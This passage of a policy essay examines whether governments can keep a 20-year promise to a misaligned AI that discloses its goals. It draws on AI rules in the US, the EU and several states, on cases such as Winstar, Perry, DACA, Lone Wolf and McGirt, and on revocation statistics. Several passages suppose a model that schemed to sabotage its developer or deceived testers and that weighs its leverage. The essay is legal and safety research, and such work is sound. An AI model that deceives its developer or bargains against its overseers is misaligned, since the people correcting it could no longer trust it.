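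| August framework | Reportedly, a review of up to 30 days with secure handling of the model | The officials who run it and the companies they have briefed |
| September accord | Internal controls, an outside audit and supervision by the board | The company's staff and directors, and its auditor |

The public cannot read the framework, and although it can read the order and the accord, it has little way of finding out whether anyone is following them. If the NSA skipped a review or an auditor missed a serious fault, outsiders would probably learn of it only through a leak or an accident.

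### New evidence and old promises

Order 14409 is evidence that a revoked commitment can return, even without a change of government. Trump was still president and his party still controlled Congress, but models had become better at hacking, and he found a use for part of what he had cancelled. A government may well revive a commitment that serves its own interests, though not necessarily in full. Trump did not bring back the compulsory reports.

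Restoring a policy also helps only where people can repair the loss. A president can restart testing after a 16-month gap, but if an office deletes a model's weights in the fifth year of a 20-year promise to keep them, a later president cannot bring the model back.

Policy also changed direction several times under one president. Between 21 May and 29 September, Trump declined to sign one order on reviewing models and signed another, his administration forced a model off the market, and he vowed to "never stifle" AI. This is Gilardi's credibility problem, and it means a 20-year promise could fail between elections as well as after them.

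There is a good case for these changes, because governments ought to respond to new evidence. The order's opening section presents it as a response to evolving capabilities. Nobody outside Anthropic could have judged Mythos in January 2025. It would have been reckless for a president to ignore the company's warning in 2026 for the sake of consistency, and a statute that fixed the policy of early 2025 might have prevented the June order.

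But a sensible change can still harm people who relied on the earlier policy. Suppose a developer hired staff in 2024 to prepare for Biden's quarterly reports, laid them off after the revocation, and then had to recruit people with security clearances for the 2026 review. The developer would have lost money each time, even though each government decision might have been reasonable at the time.

A government could reduce this harm by revising its general testing rules as often as the evidence required while still meeting its obligations to anyone who had acted on a specific promise. Order 14409 does not provide for this, because section 5 rules out any enforceable benefit.

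This would be harder with a misaligned AI, because the disclosure would itself be new evidence. Officials who learned that the model had been planning to sabotage its developer could sincerely say that circumstances had changed.

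## AI safety rules made by legislatures

The American and British cases may reveal little about what a determined government could promise by law, because Donald Trump could revoke Joe Biden's order alone and neither country's institute had a founding statute. The European Union and several American states did pass AI laws, and their record only partly supports the idea that laws are harder to reverse. The EU needed eight months and several public votes to postpone part of its AI Act, and the Act's duties on the most powerful models began on schedule. Colorado's legislature, however, replaced its AI law before any company had to obey it.

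### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), became law in August 2024, with duties starting in stages over the next three years. It bans a few uses of AI, sets rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, including frontier models), and places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan.

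The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building one. They must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which under the EU's code of practice include loss of human control. The Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties until 2 August 2026, the date the Act had set from the start.

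The European Commission can now demand information, examine a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

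The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, moved several of the Act's dates. It came into force six days before the enforcement powers began.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
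| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National schemes for trying out new AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
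| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

For some products the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in January 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk rules from the first sale under the old dates, but under the new ones it can sell the same design to private employers indefinitely without meeting them. If the software is meant for public authorities, the company has until August 2030 to comply.

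The omnibus also weakened at least one duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

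Some later changes will be easier to make. By August 2027 the Commission must list the high-risk products for which it will limit certain duties because other EU safety laws give equal protection. Neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has to approve the list, though either can block it within three months.

Other parts of the omnibus made the law stricter. The Commission's AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. This is close to what the 20-year bargain needs, which is a public body that turns a company's promise into a legal duty. But this power covers only commitments to comply with the Act, which does not require anyone to preserve a model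 for the model's own sake.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to do all this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus requires the Commission to provide adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget, so enforcement could weaken without any change to the law.

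### How the EU changed its mind

Amending the Act took 250 days from proposal to entry into force:

1. **19 November 2025:** the Commission proposed the omnibus.
2. **13 March 2026:** the Council agreed its negotiating position, as MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* records.
3. **26 March:** Parliament adopted its own position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.
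4. **7 May:** negotiators for the two bodies reached a provisional deal, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports.
5. **16 June:** Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.
6. **29 June:** the Council adopted it, the date on the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).
7. **27 July:** the omnibus came into force.

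In the Council, a law of this kind normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. So no single government could have postponed the Act, and an election in one country would rarely change the result.

The deadline also favoured the Act. If the negotiations had lasted another week or two, the high-risk duties would have begun by default on 2 August, and anyone who wanted a delay would have had to seek it after they had taken effect. A president can end an executive order without having to persuade anyone by a particular date.

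Requiring many bodies to agree protects a rule only if at least one of them wants to keep it. Here the Commission, most governments and a large majority in Parliament all wanted the delay, though support in Parliament fell from 89% of the members taking part in March to 65% in June, mostly because many more abstained.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The omnibus says that these problems made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since a company can't easily follow an unfinished standard, but it is also worrying, because a public authority can create this ground by working slowly. An office that had promised to run an old model again in 20 years could neglect the equipment, then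 truthfully report that it was not ready.

Lawfare reports that the Commission first wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty and the Commission less discretion, although the original dates were also fixed and were still changed.

Parliament's two lead negotiators described the result differently. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while the liberal Michael McNamara stressed "preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara is right about frontier models, whose rules the omnibus hardly changed. Kokalari's description is closer for someone whose job application goes through a high-risk system. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes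 "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems. The act required developers of high-risk systems to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination in areas such as housing, hiring and health care. The legislature later delayed its effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June.

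On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing mainly that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department objected both to making developers take account of characteristics such as race and to allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity.

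xAI and Colorado's attorney general, who is responsible for enforcing the law, jointly requested the federal court's order of 27 April, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains. Under its terms, xAI would wait for the state to write detailed rules before asking for an injunction. In return, the attorney general would not penalize companies for violations up to 14 days after the court ruled on that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court stayed enforcement, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* refers to an injunction. Both descriptions are misleading because they suggest that a judge had found fault with the law.

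Seventeen days later Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It dropped the risk-management programmes, the annual impact assessments and the broad duties on discrimination. EPIC, a privacy group that wanted stronger protection, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so people harmed by a company's violation cannot sue under it. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The April agreement also covered any replacement law, so xAI can still ask the court to block this one.

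Colorado's law had the formal protection of a statute, since both chambers of the legislature and the governor had to approve its replacement, just as they had approved the original. They approved it five weeks after xAI sued. Federal pressure probably hurried them, but it doesn't explain everything, since the legislature had already postponed the law before the lawsuit. Polis had also publicly supported a proposal in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The law had few determined defenders among the people able to block its repeal, a weakness that Stasavage's argument about early modern borrowers would predict.

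Colorado's original law and the EU's high-risk rules were also alike in that neither had started to apply. Before a rule applies, no inspectors' jobs depend on it and few companies have paid to comply, so repealing it takes away nothing that people are used to having. This may make such rules easier to reverse, though there are exceptions, such as the EU's duty on staff knowledge, and a handful of cases can't establish the pattern. If the pattern holds, it matters for the 20-year promise. Storage would begin at once and might become routine, but the duty to pay the model or run it again would not apply for two decades, so nobody would be used to carrying it out.

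### California and New York

California and New York passed narrower laws for developers of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as Biden's Executive Order 14110. All of these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

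New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Its start date is 1 January 2027.

Within a year, SB 53, a California statute, had restored part of what Trump cancelled in January 2025. Order 14110 required developers to give their test results to the federal government, while SB 53 relies more on what they publish. But no president can revoke SB 53 alone. California's legislature would have to repeal it, or a court or Congress would have to override it.

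### Federal pressure on the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. This rule, called pre-emption, allows Congress to cancel a state's promise without the state's consent. A president has no such power, so Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 had to work indirectly. It directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that did not fit a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and called for a bill that would override state rules.

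The attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to LexBlog, its first visible action was the intervention in Colorado. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this was apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The equal protection argument would be of little use against California's and New York's laws, which concern catastrophic accidents and misuse. But the department also argued that Colorado's disclosure rules forced companies to speak, and that argument might also work against the other two laws, because both require developers to publish information.

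Congress has been less willing to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A milder version appeared on 4 June 2026 in Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for only three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

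The draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The freeze would probably have covered both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since they regulate how companies develop models.

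Suppose California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, put the 20-year promise to a model into state law. A later state legislature could repeal it, and Congress could override it even if California wanted to keep it. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in any year, the promise would have about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82% if only the state legislature could end it. No higher legislature could override a federal statute, but a federal statute would be much harder to pass. EU member states are in a similar position to California because EU law takes precedence over theirs. The omnibus moved some supervision from national regulators to the AI Office.

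### After the November 2026 midterms

Congress had passed none of these federal bills by the election on 3 November 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before then was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

Democrats won the House and the Senate and will control both from January 2027. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists the powers this gives them, including investigations, more leverage in spending negotiations, and the ability to block the president's nominees. They will also decide which bills reach a vote. Supporters of pre-emption already needed some Democratic senators, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. From January they will also need the support of the Democratic leaders of both chambers.

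Democrats cannot make AI law alone either. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, put the Democrats' likely maximum at 56 senators and 261 representatives.

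The election therefore increased the number of people who have to agree before federal AI law can change. That gives SB 53 and the RAISE Act more protection from Congress, but none from the Justice Department's lawsuits. It also protects Order 14365, because a bill to cancel it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, though the next president could revoke it alone.

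## Earlier government promises to particular parties

Governments have often made promises to parties that gave something up in return, including banks, lenders, migrants, tribal nations and other states. A misaligned AI would likewise give something up by disclosing its goals. Courts have examined some of the broken promises in detail. The beneficiaries usually got something, but seldom everything they were promised.

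### Favourable accounting for savings banks

In the early 1980s hundreds of American savings banks, known as thrifts, failed because they had to pay depositors more interest than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close all the insolvent ones. In 1985 regulators estimated the cost at $15.8 billion, and the fund had $4.55 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996) describes how regulators instead persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones, offering the buyers favourable accounting because there was too little cash.

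A thrift had to hold a minimum amount of capital as a cushion against losses. Taking over a thrift with more debts than assets would normally have put the buyer below that minimum. Regulators let buyers record the shortfall as an asset called goodwill, count it as capital, and write it off over as long as 40 years. Glendale Federal, for example, had a net worth of $277 million and took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, the merger would have left Glendale insolvent by about $460 million.

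In 1989 Congress barred thrifts from counting goodwill toward their core capital, with a partial exception that ended by 1995. Three of the buyers sued.

| Buyer | Year of deal | Time allowed to write off goodwill | Years until Congress changed the rule | What happened to the thrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glendale | 1981 | 40 years | 8 | Survived by raising private capital |
| Winstar | 1984 | 35 years | 5 | Regulators seized and liquidated it |
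| Statesman | 1988 | 25 years | 1 | Regulators seized and liquidated it |

None of the three promises lasted more than a fifth of its term. Congress knew the bill would break them. Opponents complained that it changed the rules "in the middle of the game", while Representative Dan Rostenkowski, a supporter, argued that the agreements were not "written in stone". Supporters defeated two amendments that would have given the buyers some protection. They had a serious reason, since generous accounting had hidden how weak the industry was, and by one estimate the crisis had cost the public $140 billion by 1995.

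The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The buyers had not asked for an exemption from the 1989 law. Four justices treated the promise as a kind of insurance and borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow cannot make it rain but accepts the risk that it will stay dry. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the law, but they could agree to cover the buyers' losses if it did.

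The decision came seven years after the law changed and left a lower court to set the damages. It could not restore the two thrifts that regulators had liquidated. In a later case from the same crisis, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in contract claims against the US government, upheld damages for plaintiffs whose promised benefits Congress had removed, but only up to the amount available under the original contract.

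A contract's wording could decide a case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes one in which the appeals court found that Alfred Hughes and his fellow plaintiffs had accepted the risk of regulatory change. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) advised that damages in the savings bank cases should come from a fund for the old deposit insurer's obligations. This probably weakened damages as a deterrent, because the legislators who broke the promises did not have to provide the money.

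### The gold clause

John Perry persuaded the Supreme Court that the government had broken a binding promise to him, but he recovered nothing. He held a $10,000 war bond from 1918, payable in gold coin "of the present standard of value". The clause protected lenders against a fall in the value of the dollar. In June 1933 Congress resolved that borrowers, including the government, could repay such debts dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. In January 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cut the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.24.

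Perry wanted as many new dollars as it would take to match the gold in 10,000 old ones:

10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15 5/21 = $16,931.25

John Perry held a U.S. government bond that promised payment in gold, but the Treasury offered him $10,000 in paper currency. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the gold clause in the government's own bonds. The Constitution allows Congress to borrow "on the credit of the United States", and the Court reasoned that this credit would mean nothing if Congress could withdraw the pledge whenever it became inconvenient. The same day, the Court allowed Congress to override gold clauses in private contracts. A government's promise may therefore have some protection that a company's lacks.

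However, the Court found that Perry had not shown any loss. The government had lawfully taken gold coin out of circulation and restricted its export, so the coin's value to him would have depended on what he could legally do with it in the United States. He had not tried to show that $10,000 in the new currency bought less than the promised gold would have bought under those rules. The Court thought paying him the larger sum would enrich him unjustly, and the court where he had sued could not award token damages.

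Justice Harlan Stone agreed that Perry should lose, but saw no use in assuring him of an "inviolable right" while denying him any remedy. Four other justices dissented. McReynolds (1935), who wrote for them, described the effect of cancelling the clauses as "repudiation of national obligations". About $12 billion of the roughly $28.5 billion public debt still carried a gold clause, and at Perry's rate the holders could have claimed an extra $8.3 billion.

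The same reasoning could defeat a guarantee to an AI. Suppose a government promised to run a retired model again in 20 years, and a later law banned running any model that had deceived its developer. If a court valued the broken promise by what people could lawfully do with the weights, it might conclude that the model and its trustees had lost nothing.

### Legal limits on government liability

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to most contract claims for money, which is why Perry and the savings bank buyers could go to court, but it can withdraw that consent. In Perry's case, the Court called immunity a matter of procedure and said that a contract remained "binding upon the conscience of the sovereign" even without a remedy. Stone pointed out that the government could end the right to sue over gold clauses,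 and Congress did so later in 1935.

Another limit is the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that Acts restricting later parliaments "bind not". This is still the basic rule in Britain.

American legislatures have somewhat more power to commit themselves, because the Constitution binds them. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Georgia had tried to take back land that an earlier legislature had granted. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal its predecessors' laws, but held that it cannot undo an act already completed under them. He relied on the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts, which does not apply to the federal government. Congress can also partly bind later Congresses by creating legal rights, but four justices in the savings bank case said the extent of this power "remains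 somewhat obscure".

Marshall's distinction matters for how a government would write a guarantee. Putting money into a trust for the model's chosen cause today completes a transfer, but a later legislature could still cancel a promise to make the payment in 20 years.

Under the unmistakability rule, courts will not conclude that a government has contracted away a power such as taxation or regulation unless the contract clearly shows it. In a 1982 case, companies with leases to extract oil and gas from the Jicarilla Apache Tribe's land argued that the tribe could not impose a new tax on what they extracted. The leases did not mention taxes, so the tribe kept its power to tax. The rule does not apply to routine purchases, such as food for the army.

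The justices disagreed about how this rule applied to the savings banks. Four thought it irrelevant, because the buyers wanted only money and Congress remained free to regulate. Antonin Scalia and two others thought that it applied, but that the promises were clear enough to satisfy it. Otherwise, he argued, the government would have promised to regulate in a certain way only for as long as it chose to. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that the main opinion drastically reduced the rule's scope. Because no line of reasoning had a majority, a guarantee to an AI would be safer if it satisfied both groups, with an explicit promise and an explicit duty to pay if a new law prevented the government from keeping it.

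The sovereign acts rule protects a government when a law it passes for everyone happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. A man named Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. The federal railway administration then stopped carrying silk by freight, and the price fell before his shipment arrived. In 1925 the Supreme Court refused him damages because the freight ban was a "public and general" act and not a decision about his contract.

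Three justices thought the 1989 banking law was different because a substantial part of its effect was to free the government from its own contracts. A fourth joined them on the narrower ground that the agreements had already made the government responsible for changes in the law. A ban on storing any model that had tried to deceive its testers would look more like the silk embargo, because it would apply to every developer. The government might then owe nothing for breaking its own storage promise unless the agreement had covered such a ban.

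An older doctrine, reserved powers, could also matter a good deal for a misaligned AI. Mississippi once gave a company a charter to run lotteries, then outlawed lotteries a year later. The Supreme Court decided in 1880 that a state cannot bargain away its power to protect public health, safety and morals. A later government that wanted to destroy a dangerous model would have an obvious public safety argument. Under the savings bank decision, though, a government can still promise compensation. A contract might therefore require the government to pay compensation for deleting the model, even if the contract could not legally prevent the deletion.

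### Migrants who came as children

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). People who had arrived in the United States as children and had no legal right to stay could apply for two years' protection from deportation and for permission to work. About 700,000 people did so. Wolfman (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, notes that the department set up the programme by memorandum, without going through the public procedure for making a regulation.

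DACA applicants took a risk much like the model's in the 20-year bargain. They had to identify themselves to the department that could deport them, and could not take that information back if the programme ended.

Donald Trump's administration announced in September 2017 that it would end Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to four because the department had not properly considered how far people had come to rely on the programme, for example in their jobs and education. But the ruling was only about procedure. On whether the department could end DACA, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "All parties agree that it may" (quoted in Fishman, 2023, *(Chief Justice) Roberts’ Rules of Reliance*, an article critical of the ruling).

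The recipients therefore gained time. The Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission* reports Justice Samuel Alito's complaint, in his dissent, that the courts had stopped the administration from ending DACA "during an entire Presidential term". Joe Biden, who supported the programme, took office seven months after the decision. Delay can be valuable when the next government may be friendlier. This delay would have been less valuable if Trump's officials had explained the rescission better at the start, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought a later memorandum from the department had already given adequate reasons.

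Like the AI executive orders, the 2012 memorandum stated that it conferred no substantive right. Roberts thought the department should have weighed this statement against people's reliance, but that it did not make their reliance irrelevant. Similar wording in a guarantee to an AI might therefore prevent anyone from enforcing the promise but still let someone challenge how an agency ended it. A challenge would help only if the agency announced its decision before deleting the weights. The law behind the DACA ruling applies to agencies and not to the president personally, so the same argument could not have saved Biden's AI order.

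### Treaties with tribal nations

Tribal nations had formal treaties with the United States but little political power to enforce them. An AI would similarly lack the power to enforce a government's guarantees. Tribal nations are communities of people, however, and the comparison is not evidence of whether an AI has similar moral claims.

Under a treaty of 1867, the United States could acquire land that the Kiowa and Comanche tribes held in common only if at least three quarters of the adult men signed an agreement. The Apache tribe joined the arrangement through a separate treaty. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to give up more than 2 million acres. Whether that was enough depended on how many men there were:

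| Count | Adult men | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Local federal agent's certificate, 1892 | 562 | 81% |
| Payment roll of early 1893, men aged 21 and over | 639 | 71% |
| Payment roll of early 1893, men over 18 | 725 | 63% |

The tribes also alleged that interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre, although the agreement offered about $1. In 1899 a council reportedly attended by 571 men asked Congress not to put the agreement into effect. Congress put it into effect the next year, in a law whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The law included changes to the agreement that Congress had never submitted to the tribes.

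A Kiowa man named Lone Wolf sued, and the government opened the land to settlers while his appeal was pending. The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It held that Congress had full authority over tribal property and could override a treaty. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, and declined to examine the alleged fraud or the missing signatures. The tribes would have to seek redress for any injury from Congress, which had broken the promise. They were left with individual plots and 480,000 acres of common grazing land. The price for the rest was $2 million, but Congress held back some of the money while two other tribes claimed the land.

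Two parts of the Court's reasoning would be worrying for a guarantee to an AI. The justices based Congress's power partly on the tribes' dependence on the United States, and refused to read the treaty in a way that might stop Congress from acting in an emergency. A stored model would depend entirely on whoever kept it, and officials could easily describe a misaligned one as an emergency. EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that the Court has never overturned the decision, though later rulings recognised some constitutional limits on Congress's power over tribes.

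A different treaty promise fared better in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). In the 1830s the United States forced the Creek Nation to move west and promised it a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. Oklahoma later acted for about a century as though the Creek reservation no longer existed. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom the state had convicted of serious sexual offences, argued that only the federal government could prosecute him because the crimes had taken place on the reservation. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four because Congress, though it had broken many of its promises to the Creeks, had never passed a law that clearly ended the reservation.

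The Supreme Court recognized the Creek Nation's reservation boundaries for federal criminal law. The Nation did not get back land that other people now owned, and Congress can still end the reservation if it says so clearly. In 2022 the Court allowed Oklahoma to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native victims there.

The Creek decision offers some protection against official neglect, because decades of it did not cancel the promise. A similar rule could help an AI whose guarantee officials had quietly stopped honouring, as long as somebody still had the weights. It may also matter that a prisoner brought the case to overturn his own conviction. The Creek Nation supported him in court, but the promise came before the justices because someone outside the original agreement had a reason to rely on it.

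### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions that year, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

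Iran had received a little over two years of sanctions relief. It took the United States to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, and in October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt some humanitarian goods from the sanctions. The United States responded by announcing that it would leave that treaty too. Iran had more power outside court, and in 2019 it began to exceed the nuclear agreement's limits on uranium enrichment.

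Iran could retaliate because it had kept its scientists and much of its equipment. A model would have no such leverage after its disclosure. A developer could reduce this problem by asking for information in stages and giving something in return at each stage, so that neither side has to trust the other with the whole bargain. But a model's first admission that it is misaligned may be most of what the developer wants to know.

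The senators' letter was also useful to Iran, which could accept the deal knowing that the promise might not outlast one president, and could value early sanctions relief more than relief due later. A model whose training data included this history would likewise have reason to value early benefits more than those promised for later.

### Preventing a breach or putting a price on it

A promise can be hard to break because a court or another body will stop the breach, or because the promisor, though free to break it, would have to pay. Holmes thought an ordinary contract was only ever the second kind, a promise to perform or pay damages.

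| Promise | Could anyone stop the breach? | Did the beneficiary get compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for savings banks | No | Yes, a right to damages |
| Gold clause | The Court held the cancellation invalid, with no practical benefit to Perry | No |
| Protection under DACA | Yes, until officials gave proper reasons | No |
| Consent under the 1867 treaty | No | Congress paid for the land on terms it set |
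| Creek reservation | Yes, unless Congress passed a clear law | No |
| Relief for Iran | No | No |

If a government must pay damages when it breaks a contract, it can change course and still protect people who relied on the old policy. The main opinion in the savings bank case quotes legal scholars who prefer damages for this reason. It adds that a government that could escape its contracts by passing new laws would lose credibility and have to pay more for future agreements.

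The value of compensation to an AI can be added to the earlier calculation. Let *P* be the chance that the promise survives 20 years, with *V* still the value of the reward. Suppose that after a breach the model's trustees have a chance *q* of winning damages, and that the damages replace a share *c* of the reward's value. The offer is then worth:

*V* × [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *q* × *c*]

With a 5% yearly risk of breach, *P* is 36%. If the trustees had an 80% chance of winning damages that replaced half the reward after a breach, the offer's expected value would rise from 36% to about 62% of *V*. The reward would then need to be worth about 1.6 times as much as silence, compared with nearly three times without damages. The prospect of paying damages might also deter officials from breaking the promise, which would raise *P*.

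These figures depend heavily on what the model wants. Money can replace a lost donation to a cause the model favours, so *c* could be close to 1 for that part of the bargain. If the model mainly wants to run again, money may be worth almost nothing to it. Perry's case is a reason for caution about *q*, since he had no claim to damages even after proving that the government had broken a binding promise.

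A government could treat the parts of the 20-year promise differently. It could reserve the right to refuse to run a dangerous model and agree to pay if it did. No court can reverse the deletion of the weights, so the agreement should try to prevent it. It could require the government to give the model's trustees several months' notice before any deletion, which would at least give them time to ask a court to stop it.

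## How long executive orders, agencies and laws usually last

Political scientists have found that American presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders issued since 1937, while more than half of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by 1997. These records cover thousands of decisions, so they are a better guide to the usual odds of reversal than a handful of AI cases. But many of the decisions were routine, and none was a promise to an AI.

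### Executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, the political scientist Thrower (2017) studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order will be revoked in a given year if it has lasted until then. Orders lasted longer if they cited a recent statute, concerned foreign policy, or dated from a period of divided government, when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Thrower argues that these orders lasted longer because they tend to be less controversial.

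Thrower's later study, *Between Two Fires* (2023), covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013 and estimates the yearly chances of revocation and amendment together. Presidents revoked 33% of the orders and made substantive amendments to 11%. The average chance of revocation was 1.1% a year. If that rate were constant, about 80% of orders would survive 20 years.

The odds that a president would revoke an order were 86% lower under divided government than when one party held both the presidency and Congress. They were also much lower when the president was unpopular. When Congress was better able to overturn a president's orders, presidents revoked fewer old orders and amended more. Orders that cited a recent statute were also less likely to be revoked and more likely to be amended. A statutory basis may therefore protect a promise from being revoked but not from being amended.

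Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, checked Thrower's 2017 results and extended the data to 2021. They found that the estimated effect of divided government could change size, or even direction, depending on which other factors the model included. Disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one who inherited it was the most reliable predictor of revocation. The 2023 study uses a different model but draws on much of the same record, so its 86% figure also warrants caution.

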